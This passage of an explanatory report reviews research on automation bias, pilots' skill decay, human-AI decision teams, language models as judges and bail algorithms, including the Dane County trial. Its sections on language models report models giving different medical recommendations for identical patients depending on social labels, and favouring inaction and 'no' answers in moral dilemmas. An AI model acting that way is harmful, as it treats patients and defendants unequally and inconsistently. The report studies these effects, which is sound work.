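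Bainbridge also pointed out that if an organisation installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff have no obvious basis for judging when the machine is wrong. Asking them to approve each decision gives them a task that the organisation has already concluded they do badly. This problem applies to judges as much as to plant operators.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variability in how people work is indispensable, and that few of the usual safety measures would succeed without it. The case for removing noise concerns a different kind of variation. A pilot who departs from routine because the runway has iced over is responding to a relevant fact, while two judges who treat comparable asylum claims in opposite ways are not. A machine that removes all variation removes the useful kind along with the noise.

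### Missed events and false alarms

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested part of Bainbridge's argument in the 1990s by giving people a flying task with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes the method in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students at a desktop simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

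Half of the students had a computer aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. There were 100 events in about 67 minutes of flying. The aid failed to announce six events, and for another six it recommended a response that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka calls such a miss an omission error. Neither group received a prompt for these events, so the only difference between them was that one had become used to receiving prompts.

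The students also followed the aid when it was wrong. On average they obeyed 3.92 of the six false instructions, or 65%, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none. Skitka calls these commission errors. Like omission errors, they are a form of automation bias.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy but followed it anyway, so blind faith in it does not explain the result. The aid was right 94% of the time when it announced events, but the students guessed 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Students who saw the aid as a way to offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the researchers compared this to social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort when they share a task with others.

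The students with the aid still did better overall. On average, they responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others, because the aid caught many ordinary events that unaided students missed or got wrong. Reporting only the missed events and false alarms would wrongly suggest that the aid made people worse at the task.

Skitka's team then tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce omission or commission errors, although the second person also had multiplication problems to do. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one helped. Training that explained automation bias and how to prevent it reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on omissions. Merely telling an employee to check a machine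 is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 airline pilots instead of students. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alert system falsely reported one. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down, but they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Some remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

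That false memory could mislead anyone who investigates a decision later. A pilot who sincerely reports having checked may be wrong, and the same could be true of an official who says that a computer's recommendation matched the rest of the file.

The pilots' experiment also tested whether accountability helps. Telling some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who described themselves as accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that making people formally responsible will make them vigilant.

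### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge expected physical skills to deteriorate without practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this with 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). They varied the level of automation during routine and abnormal flights, introduced equipment failures, and graded the pilots' performance.

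The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills better than Bainbridge's argument would suggest. Their control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. The cognitive skills needed for manual flying had declined more. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It* gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills, like riding a bicycle, tend to last once learned well, whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and think about the situation.

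This makes the problem harder to fix, because having pilots fly by hand for a few minutes on each trip would mostly exercise their manual skills, which are the ones that last. To practise working out where the aircraft is or which instrument has failed, pilots have to do it without the computer's answer on the screen.

The estimates are rough because the study had 16 pilots, and the researchers tested each one at a single point in their career rather than over several years. They could therefore infer skill decay from poor performance and from what pilots reported about their practice, but not observe it. The pilots had also learned to fly before relying on automation. New members of a profession who learn with automation from the start may never acquire these skills, and an experiment on experienced pilots cannot measure that. Researchers have more recently looked for skill loss among doctors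 who work with AI.

### Teams of people and machines

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person received the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the analysis mostly tests decision aids.

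The teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. If accuracy on the researchers' tasks were all that mattered, it would usually have been better to use only the stronger partner.

The average combines two situations with very different results. Adding the AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but adding people reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and co-authors, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

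| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell which of the AI's answers to reject. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't, so when they override the AI they often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Bainbridge identified the same problem by reasoning forty years earlier. This explanation also fits the finding that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

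Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answers and having it state how confident it was, made no significant difference to how well teams did. The type of task did matter. Teams lost accuracy when choosing between fixed options, as most high-stakes decisions require, but tended to gain when creating something such as text or images, although that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Kuncel's findings on hiring would support giving people and machines separate parts of the task in advance, but only three of the experiments did this, so there is little evidence on how well it works.

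Comparing the teams with the better partner is also somewhat harsh on them. The researchers identified the better partner from the results, which may partly reflect luck, but an organisation must choose before seeing any results. A hospital that doesn't know whether its doctors or its software read scans better may reasonably prefer a team that beats the doctors.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) pose a stronger challenge in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, for which they re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session with no practice, a median of 30 trials and no feedback on answers, so participants had almost no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback.

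Teams that received feedback slightly outperformed the better partner and teams without it did slightly worse, but neither result was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, which was associated with a gain of 0.30 when teams received feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they did not. Perhaps explanations help only people who can find out whether the explanations were good, and otherwise just make the AI more persuasive. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation across studies, since none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The estimate for explanations with feedback also rests on only 24 results.

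If teams need feedback to work well, some professions will benefit much more than others. A radiologist can often learn within weeks what a biopsy found. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court, and an asylum judge may never hear what happened to an applicant after deportation. Berger and colleagues note that late, noisy or missing feedback makes learning harder, so courts may remain close to the pessimistic result.

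### Doctors who receive wrong advice from a language model

The automated aid in Skitka's experiments issued short commands. A language model gives advice and reasons in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to spot. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

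Doctors given error-free advice scored 85% on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, as one would expect, scores on each of them fell by more than 20 points. The doctors could ignore the advice and consult other sources, and they had been warned in training about errors of this kind.

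The comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the gap combines two effects. The wrong advice may have misled some doctors, and others may have lacked help they needed. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated these effects. The experiment shows that trained doctors do not reliably catch a language model's mistakes, but it does not show that they would have done better on their own.

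### Language models as judges

Using a language model as a judge would remove the human decision-maker altogether. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran examined how such a judge would behave by giving language models cases that real judges had decided in experiments.

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) tests OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, although it was legally irrelevant, and precedent had no detectable effect on them. GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent and unaffected by sympathy, as law students had been in earlier research. Posner and Saran rewrote their instructions several times to make GPT-4o decide more like the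 judges, without success.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a dispute over a car accident that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The legal question was which state's law applied. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges gave it 52% of the time.

The judges split almost evenly on a question with a correct answer, which is a great deal of noise, while GPT-5 answered correctly every time. But the model's perfect score came from many runs of variations on one dispute, so it does not show that GPT-5 would be right about the law in every case. Accounts of the original experiments were also public before the companies trained these models, which may have helped the models. The score is also a measure of good judging only if judges should apply the law strictly. Some of the judges may have misread the law, while others may have understood it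 and preferred the result they considered just. Replacing judges who did the latter would change the court's aims as well as its accuracy, as would replacing bail judges who dislike detention.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with representative samples of Americans on written dilemmas. Many people show omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. The models showed this bias more strongly than the human participants did. In dilemmas where following a rule conflicted with the greater good, the models usually recommended inaction.

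Most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", which produces contradictions. For example, a model may answer no when someone asks whether to report a colleague, and no again when the person asks whether to keep quiet. Both tendencies appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers compared models before and after companies had tuned them to serve as chatbots, and concluded that this tuning was the likely source.

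A tendency to answer "no" would be a serious defect in a model used by a court or a benefits office. A model with this bias would lean towards detention if asked "Should we release this defendant?" and towards release if asked "Should we detain this defendant?" Cheung and colleagues did not test legal decisions, so the size of any such effect is unknown. An organisation could easily check for it by asking the model every question both ways. This check is much harder to perform on a human judge, who would remember the first question.

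### Identical patients with different labels

The same advantage makes group disparities easier to measure in a language model than in a person. Researchers can show the model the same case many times and change only the patient's social group. Mahmud Omar and colleagues did this with 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented, in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They gave nine models 32 versions of each case, one with no social label and 31 with different labels, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

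The models often gave different recommendations for identical medical facts, depending on how the patient was labelled. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as doctors considered clinically justified. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as having a high income, and often recommended basic tests or no tests for those labelled as having a low or middle income.

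Only the label differed here, so the gap between groups cannot reflect facts hidden from the researcher, as it might in court records. The disparity can also take the form of unnecessary care. An unnecessary invasive procedure can harm a patient, and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can delay treatment for a physical illness.

The doctors in this study supplied a clinical baseline but were not tested on the 32 versions of each patient. The results show that the models treated versions of the same patient differently, but not whether they did so more than doctors would. Removing the label from the file before the model reads it should close much of the gap in this experiment, but in real records it would have the same drawbacks as deleting race or sex from a risk score.

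This study and the one on moral dilemmas both appeared in the first half of 2025, and companies have since replaced the models tested in them. Posner and Saran's results show how much the choice of model can matter, but a newer model's success on a legal question is not evidence that it treats patients more equally. A hospital would need to repeat the test on the model it intends to use, and again after each update.

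### How far laboratory results carry over

Most of these experiments counted errors against known right answers. Sentencing and child protection have no such answers, so the results apply best to decisions that are unusually easy to check.

The stakes were also low, since students took part for course credit and pilots in a simulator know that nobody will die. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or the stress might make them rely on the machine more. The sessions were too short for participants to learn a machine's weaknesses or to grow complacent over years of reliable service, so the findings may overstate or understate how much people rely on machines in practice.

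The most important difference between these experiments and real work is how often the machines fail. Skitka's aid made an error about once every five and a half minutes, and Qazi and colleagues introduced errors in half of the cases that one group of doctors saw. Researchers need frequent failures to collect enough data in an hour, but a working pilot may go years without a false fire warning. Someone who hasn't seen a failure for years is probably less likely to catch the next one than a student who has just seen several.

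In Skitka's figures, the aid prevented about 0.13 errors per ordinary event. At that rate, an aid that failed on only one event in 100 would prevent roughly 13 ordinary errors for every failure. It would reduce the total number of errors even if the user mishandled every failure. It would do more harm than good only if a mishandled failure did more harm than about 13 ordinary errors combined. That is possible, because shutting down a healthy engine could easily do more than 13 times as much harm as pressing a button late.

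## Past bail decisions compared with an algorithm's choices

Researchers have used old court records to estimate whether an algorithm would have made better decisions than the judges did. Most of this work concerns bail. The best-known example, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), uses cases from New York City.

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the person, require money as security, or order detention. The court decides guilt and punishment later. Most states ask the judge to consider two risks, that the defendant will miss a court date and that they will commit another crime. In the years these researchers studied, New York law required judges to consider only the first. The decision was therefore supposed to depend on one prediction,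 and court records show whether each defendant the judge released missed a court date.

Few other legal decisions are as simple as bail. A judge deciding a sentence may also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, which court data do not measure, so an algorithm that predicted reoffending better than the judge would not necessarily choose better sentences.

### Two obstacles in the records

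Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. This gap in the data is called the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, explains that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the judges' decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

The gap can make an algorithm look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that the judge can see but that is missing from the data. Suppose a judge has 100 young defendants with identical records and 100 older ones, also with identical records. Twenty of the young defendants have the tattoo, and 12 of those 20 would miss court if released, compared with eight of the other 80. The judge jails the 20 with tattoos and releases everyone else. Of the 100 older defendants, 25 miss court.

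An algorithm trained on the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for young people and a 25% risk for older people. If it can also jail 20 people, it will choose 20 older ones. It will do much worse than the judge, but a researcher who assumes that the tattooed defendants would have behaved like the other young people will conclude that it does better.

| | Judge | Algorithm, as simulated | Algorithm, in reality |
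|---|---|---|---|
| Young defendants released | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, miss court | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Older defendants released | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Of these, miss court | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Total who miss court | 33 | 30 | 40 |

De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail to solve this problem, even when judges have no private information. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, for example, the records contain no outcomes for such defendants. The problem doesn't arise when an algorithm would jail someone the judge released, because the records show what that person did.

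The other obstacle is that judges may have goals the data do not record. For example, a judge might release a single parent who is likely to miss court, because in jail the parent would lose their job and be unable to care for their children. If an evaluation counts only missed court dates, it will treat this decision as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues call this flaw in the evaluation "omitted payoff bias". They chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges few legitimate goals in bail decisions.

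### How the New York comparison worked

Their 2017 working paper describes the method in detail, and its headline figures differ from the published ones by less than a percentage point. The team obtained records of arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges had made a release decision in 758,027 of these cases. The team set aside 203,338 of them for a final check, then used 80% of the rest to build the algorithm and 20% to test it. The inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. The judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court.

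The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and assigns each group a predicted risk. Boosting adds together the predictions of many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers chose the number and depth of trees that predicted best on data held back from training.

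About 71% of the time, the algorithm rated a released defendant who missed court as riskier than one who appeared. That is within the range of existing pretrial tools, which scored between 64% and 73% on the same measure in a review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. However, an algorithm does not have to predict very well to improve on judges who predict badly.

The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. The judges might have misjudged these people, or they might have known the risk and still considered jail too harsh. To distinguish between these explanations, the team compared lenient judges with strict ones.

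Bail cases in New York go largely to whichever judge is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse and period get similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Only a third of the additional defendants the second group jailed came from the riskiest 12%, and the rest came from across the whole range of risk. All of them would have come from the riskiest 12% if judges ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm and differed only in how much risk they would accept.

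The team could then test whose ranking was better without guessing what any jailed person would have done if released. They started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, and calculated what would have happened if the algorithm had jailed some of them, riskiest first. The second group of judges had jailed an extra 6.6 of every 100 defendants, which cut missed court dates by 9.9%. The algorithm could have achieved the same cut by jailing only 2.8 more of every 100, or a 20.1% cut by jailing 6.6 more.

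This test would be unfair to the stricter judges if the lenient ones were unusually good at spotting hidden risks, because it would credit the algorithm with the lenient judges' skill. If they were, people released by lenient judges should have behaved better than apparently similar people released by strict judges. Kleinberg and colleagues found no such difference.

### The simulated gains and their assumptions

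The best-known results come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and makes every decision. If it jailed the same share of defendants as the judges did, crime would fall by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

"Crime" here means missing a court date, because that was the risk New York judges were supposed to consider. A 24.7% fall would reduce missed court dates from 11.3 to about 8.5 per 100 defendants, and rearrests would fall by 11.1%. Training the algorithm to predict murder, rape and robbery instead would reduce rearrests for those crimes by 57.3%, from 1.4% to 0.6%, and would still slightly reduce missed court dates. It is therefore unlikely that the judges were accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less violence.

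The simulation releases some people whom the judges jailed, so selective labels are again a problem. The team assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. It also tested the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. Under that assumption, missed court dates would fall by about 14% instead of 24.7%, or jailing by 18% to 19% instead of 41.9%. Gains remain because most of them come from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released, and whose behaviour is therefore known.

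The published paper reports that an algorithm could deliver these gains while reducing racial disparities, but the basic version did not reduce them. Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of the defendants judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm would have jailed, even though it did not use race as an input. Disparities fell only in versions that ranked defendants separately within each racial group and limited how many Black and Hispanic defendants could be jailed. These versions led to only slightly more missed court dates than the basic one, but they use race explicitly, so their legal standing is uncertain.

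Another simulation suggests that noise caused some of the judges' errors. The team trained a second algorithm to predict what the judges would do, using no data on missed court dates, and then let it decide who else to jail. It did better than the judges, achieving roughly half the gain of the algorithm that predicted risk. It should have done worse if the judges made good use of what they saw in the courtroom. Algorithms that imitated individual judges also did better than the real judges, so the improvement did not come only from averaging many people's opinions. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's appearance or their own mood, apparently misled them more often than it helped.

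The team found similar results in a national dataset of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. The algorithm's choices would have reduced missed court dates and rearrests together by 18.8% at the same jailing rate, or reduced jailing by 24.5% without increasing missed court dates and rearrests. This evidence is weaker because the data did not identify the judges, so the team could not compare strict judges with lenient ones.

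### Which judges, and which decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions. As Rambachan points out, their conclusions therefore hold only if judges share the same aims and private information, and value release equally for every kind of defendant. He tests New York judges one at a time and allows their aims and information to differ.

His test looks for decisions that no reasonable aim could explain. Suppose a judge releases defendants with one kind of record, and half of them miss court. The judge jails defendants of the same race with another kind of record, although outcomes under more lenient judges show that at most 35% of them would have missed court. Even a judge who dislikes jailing people should jail the first group before the second. If the judge cares about the difference in records only because it predicts missed court dates, the choice must be a mistake.

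His estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes counts only choices that fail this demanding test, so it misses judges who predict badly in less obvious ways. The mistakes arose because judges treated people at very low and very high risk as more alike than their records justified.

Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges who made these mistakes. He scored each policy by a weighted average of the share of released defendants who missed court and the share of all defendants who went to jail, assuming the worst about unknown outcomes. In his 2022 draft, automating only the decisions at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, improved this score by up to 20%, while automating every decision could make it up to 25% worse. The results depended on the weight policymakers gave to missed court dates and to jailing. Full automation probably scored worse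 because judges have useful private information about defendants in the middle of the range, where the recorded facts are less decisive.

In the published article, Rambachan (2024) still finds that replacing judges where they make systematic mistakes improves on current practice. Even this limited change would be hard to carry out, because a court would have to identify in advance which decisions its judges would get wrong.

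### When judges override a score

New York's judges already received a recommendation from a six-item checklist but seemed to give it little weight. Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city where a more detailed score was central to the bail process. They examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

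To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many would have committed misconduct if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had gone to jail, so the researchers compared judges to estimate how they would have behaved if released. If 12% of the low-scoring defendants released by one judge commit misconduct, and 13% of those released by a judge who releases more of them do, a line through such points shows roughly what the rate would be if a judge released them all. This works because judges are randomly assigned, and so get similar cases, and because some release nearly everyone with a low score. Without using the random assignment,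 the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

They used it to arrive at the figure of 90%. The misconduct rate among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the court had followed the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way.

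How much worse the judges did than the algorithm also depends on the shape of the line. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct. If every defendant had been released, the estimated rate with a straight line is 14.7%. Because judges jailed 17% of defendants, this implies that about 9% of the jailed group would have committed misconduct. A more flexible curve gives 13.5% for all defendants, which implies only about 2% for the jailed group, and it is hard to believe that the people judges jailed were that safe. The main conclusion depends much less on the line. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case or worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

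### What the better judges seem to have used

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so private information can be valuable. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, which suggests their success was not just luck. To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them all into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger group contained every judge whose chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably included some who did do worse.

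The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. The difference in their performance seems to come from how they used facts that the score left out. The researchers built a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had. The stronger judges did better than their model, so the additional facts they used must have helped, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

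In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances when deciding whether to require money bail, while the weaker judges said they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Court records show that the weaker judges also reacted too strongly to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too weakly to warnings from pretrial staff, which predicted more. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they became more likely to jail other low-risk defendants.

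The stronger judges also more often required defendants to get addiction treatment or counselling. Some of their success may come from helping defendants return to court rather than from predicting who would, and an algorithm that only chooses between release and jail would lose that benefit. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. A court could not easily use CVs to identify its best judges and let only them override the score.

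These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything from the defendant. The finding that most overrides did harm is therefore strong evidence about rushed decisions based on written reports, but it may not apply to a judge who questions the defendant and hears from a lawyer who has prepared the case.

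### Measuring the algorithm's own discrimination

An algorithm can be more accurate than judges and still treat equally risky people differently by race. Kleinberg and colleagues looked at the racial make-up of the jail population, which cannot rule this out. The share of Black defendants in jail could be the same under judges and the algorithm even if the algorithm gave Black defendants higher risk scores than white defendants who would behave the same way.

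Arnold and colleagues found a gap of 2.5 percentage points between equally risky Black and white defendants in New York, which is large enough to affect decisions. If a court used the conventional score and jailed as many people as New York did, it would release Black defendants at a rate around 5% lower than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

Correcting only for selective labels reduced the score's mean squared error by about 12.5%, slightly more than correcting for both problems did, but it hardly changed the racial gap. A court that corrects its data for missing outcomes may therefore still have a discrimination problem.

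A designer can remove the gap by adjusting the inputs, restricting the weights, or subtracting a fixed amount from Black defendants' final scores. All three methods were about equally accurate, but only the last can be applied to more complicated models such as boosted trees. Even when the researchers adjusted a score using only released defendants, the remaining gap was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Courts that do not assign judges at random might therefore be able to reduce the problem too.

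The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates and left out rearrests, so biased policing of new offences is unlikely to explain them.

### What records can establish about a change nobody made

The records give the strongest evidence about the judges' own decisions, because this evidence requires no assumptions about jailed defendants. New York's judges released many people who were very likely to miss court, and more than half of the riskiest then missed it. The comparison of strict and lenient judges is good evidence that this happened partly because judges ranked defendants' risk poorly, as well as because they were reluctant to jail people. Estimates of what would happen if an algorithm released people whom judges had jailed are less certain, though the gains in New York remained under a very pessimistic assumption.

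A simulation can also test whether an algorithm remains useful over time. Kleinberg and colleagues trained theirs on cases up to 2012 and found that it did at least as well on cases from early 2013. But judges were still making the decisions in those months. If a score determined who went to jail, police and prosecutors might choose charges with the score in mind, which could weaken the old relationship between records and risk.

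The simulations also count jail as equally harmful to every defendant. But jail may lead one person to lose a job and do little harm to another, and an algorithm that jails the same number of people as the judges might choose those who would suffer more. The New York data contained nothing on employment or family, so nobody can check this.

The largest unknown is what judges would do with the algorithm's advice. The figures of 24.7% and 41.9% were calculated as if the algorithm made every decision, although Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use it as a decision aid. They note that overrides could increase or reduce the gains, depending on how well judges chose them. The overrides in the mid-Atlantic city suggest that smaller gains are more likely. Past decisions cannot show how judges will respond to a new tool, so researchers have also studied courts that introduced one, in a randomised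 trial and in Kentucky and Virginia.

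## Trials and phased introductions in courts, hospitals and banks

In the trial and the phased introductions in American courts, the algorithm only gave advice, which a person could ignore. Hospitals and banks have gone further and let software take over part of a task or nearly all of it.

### The Dane County trial

The randomised trial tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, a commissioner (a judicial officer) chose between a signature bond, a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant had to deposit before going home. Each hearing typically lasted three to seven minutes (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*).

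*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that staff in the trial calculated scores for every defendant, but the commissioner received a printout with the scores and a recommendation only when the case number was even. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival and prosecutors could not influence the numbers, so the two groups of defendants differed only by chance. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could hear from both lawyers, which provided information that the scores did not include.

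Accounts differ on how many people made the decisions. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* describes hearings held by a single judge, but the trial's reports refer to commissioners in the plural. The Associated Press (2019) reported on one of them, Brian Asmus, as he dealt with a man who had three pending cases and had missed a court date. Asmus called it "a close call" and followed the score, which favoured release. More than one commissioner probably took part, though one may have decided most of the cases. Either way, the trial provides detailed evidence about very few decision-makers, and other judges might respond differently.

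The main statistical analyses use 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. When the commissioner had the printout, about 24% of decisions went against the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's best-known figure, that decisions went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. But the paper's counts show that this is the rate of disagreement in hearings without a printout, where the commissioner had not seen the recommendation.

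| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Commissioner required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision differed from recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The printout therefore had some influence on who had to pay, but almost none on how many people did.

To find out whether the decisions became more accurate, the researchers again had to deal with selective labels, this time for defendants who got cash bail. Random assignment partly solves this because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If commissioners release more of these people in one group, they must be imposing needless cash bail on fewer of them, even though nobody can identify which ones. The method assumes that seeing the printout affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision.

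Imai and colleagues reported that without the printout, 705 of 943 defendants got a signature bond, of whom 211 committed a new offence and 494 did not. With the printout, 705 of 948 got one, of whom 202 committed a new offence and 503 did not. The share of all defendants who were released and then offended fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The share who were released and did not offend rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, which implies that needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Chance could easily produce differences this small. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

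### Would the score have done better alone?

The score did not decide any case by itself, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have performed. When the score recommended cash bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond, the records show what the defendant did. The outcome is missing when the commissioner demanded cash from someone for whom the score recommended a signature bond, but this happened in fewer than 10% of cases, so the researchers could calculate best-case and worst-case results for the score.

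Even in the best case, the score would have imposed needless cash bail on more people than the commissioner did. Its overall error rate was also clearly higher for violent crime. Which system a court should prefer depends on how bad it considers each mistake. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the commissioner was preferable if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds they could not determine which was preferable, and they did not find the score preferable at any value they tested.

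This result does not necessarily contradict the bail studies in which algorithms beat judges, because those studies compared the two at the same release rate. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the commissioners required it for about 25%. A stricter rule will usually lead to more needless bail, even if it is better at ranking people by risk. Greiner told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm seemed to have been set too harshly, and he and Imai argued that recalibration could fix this.

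Recalibration would help only if the score could separate risky defendants from safe ones. In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) doubt that it could. They note that people with high and low scores for the risk of missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and asked it to decide each case. Its decisions also required needless bail more often than the commissioner's did. The model is now old and the researchers tested only one prompt, so a newer model, or one that could read the police officer's account, might do better or worse.

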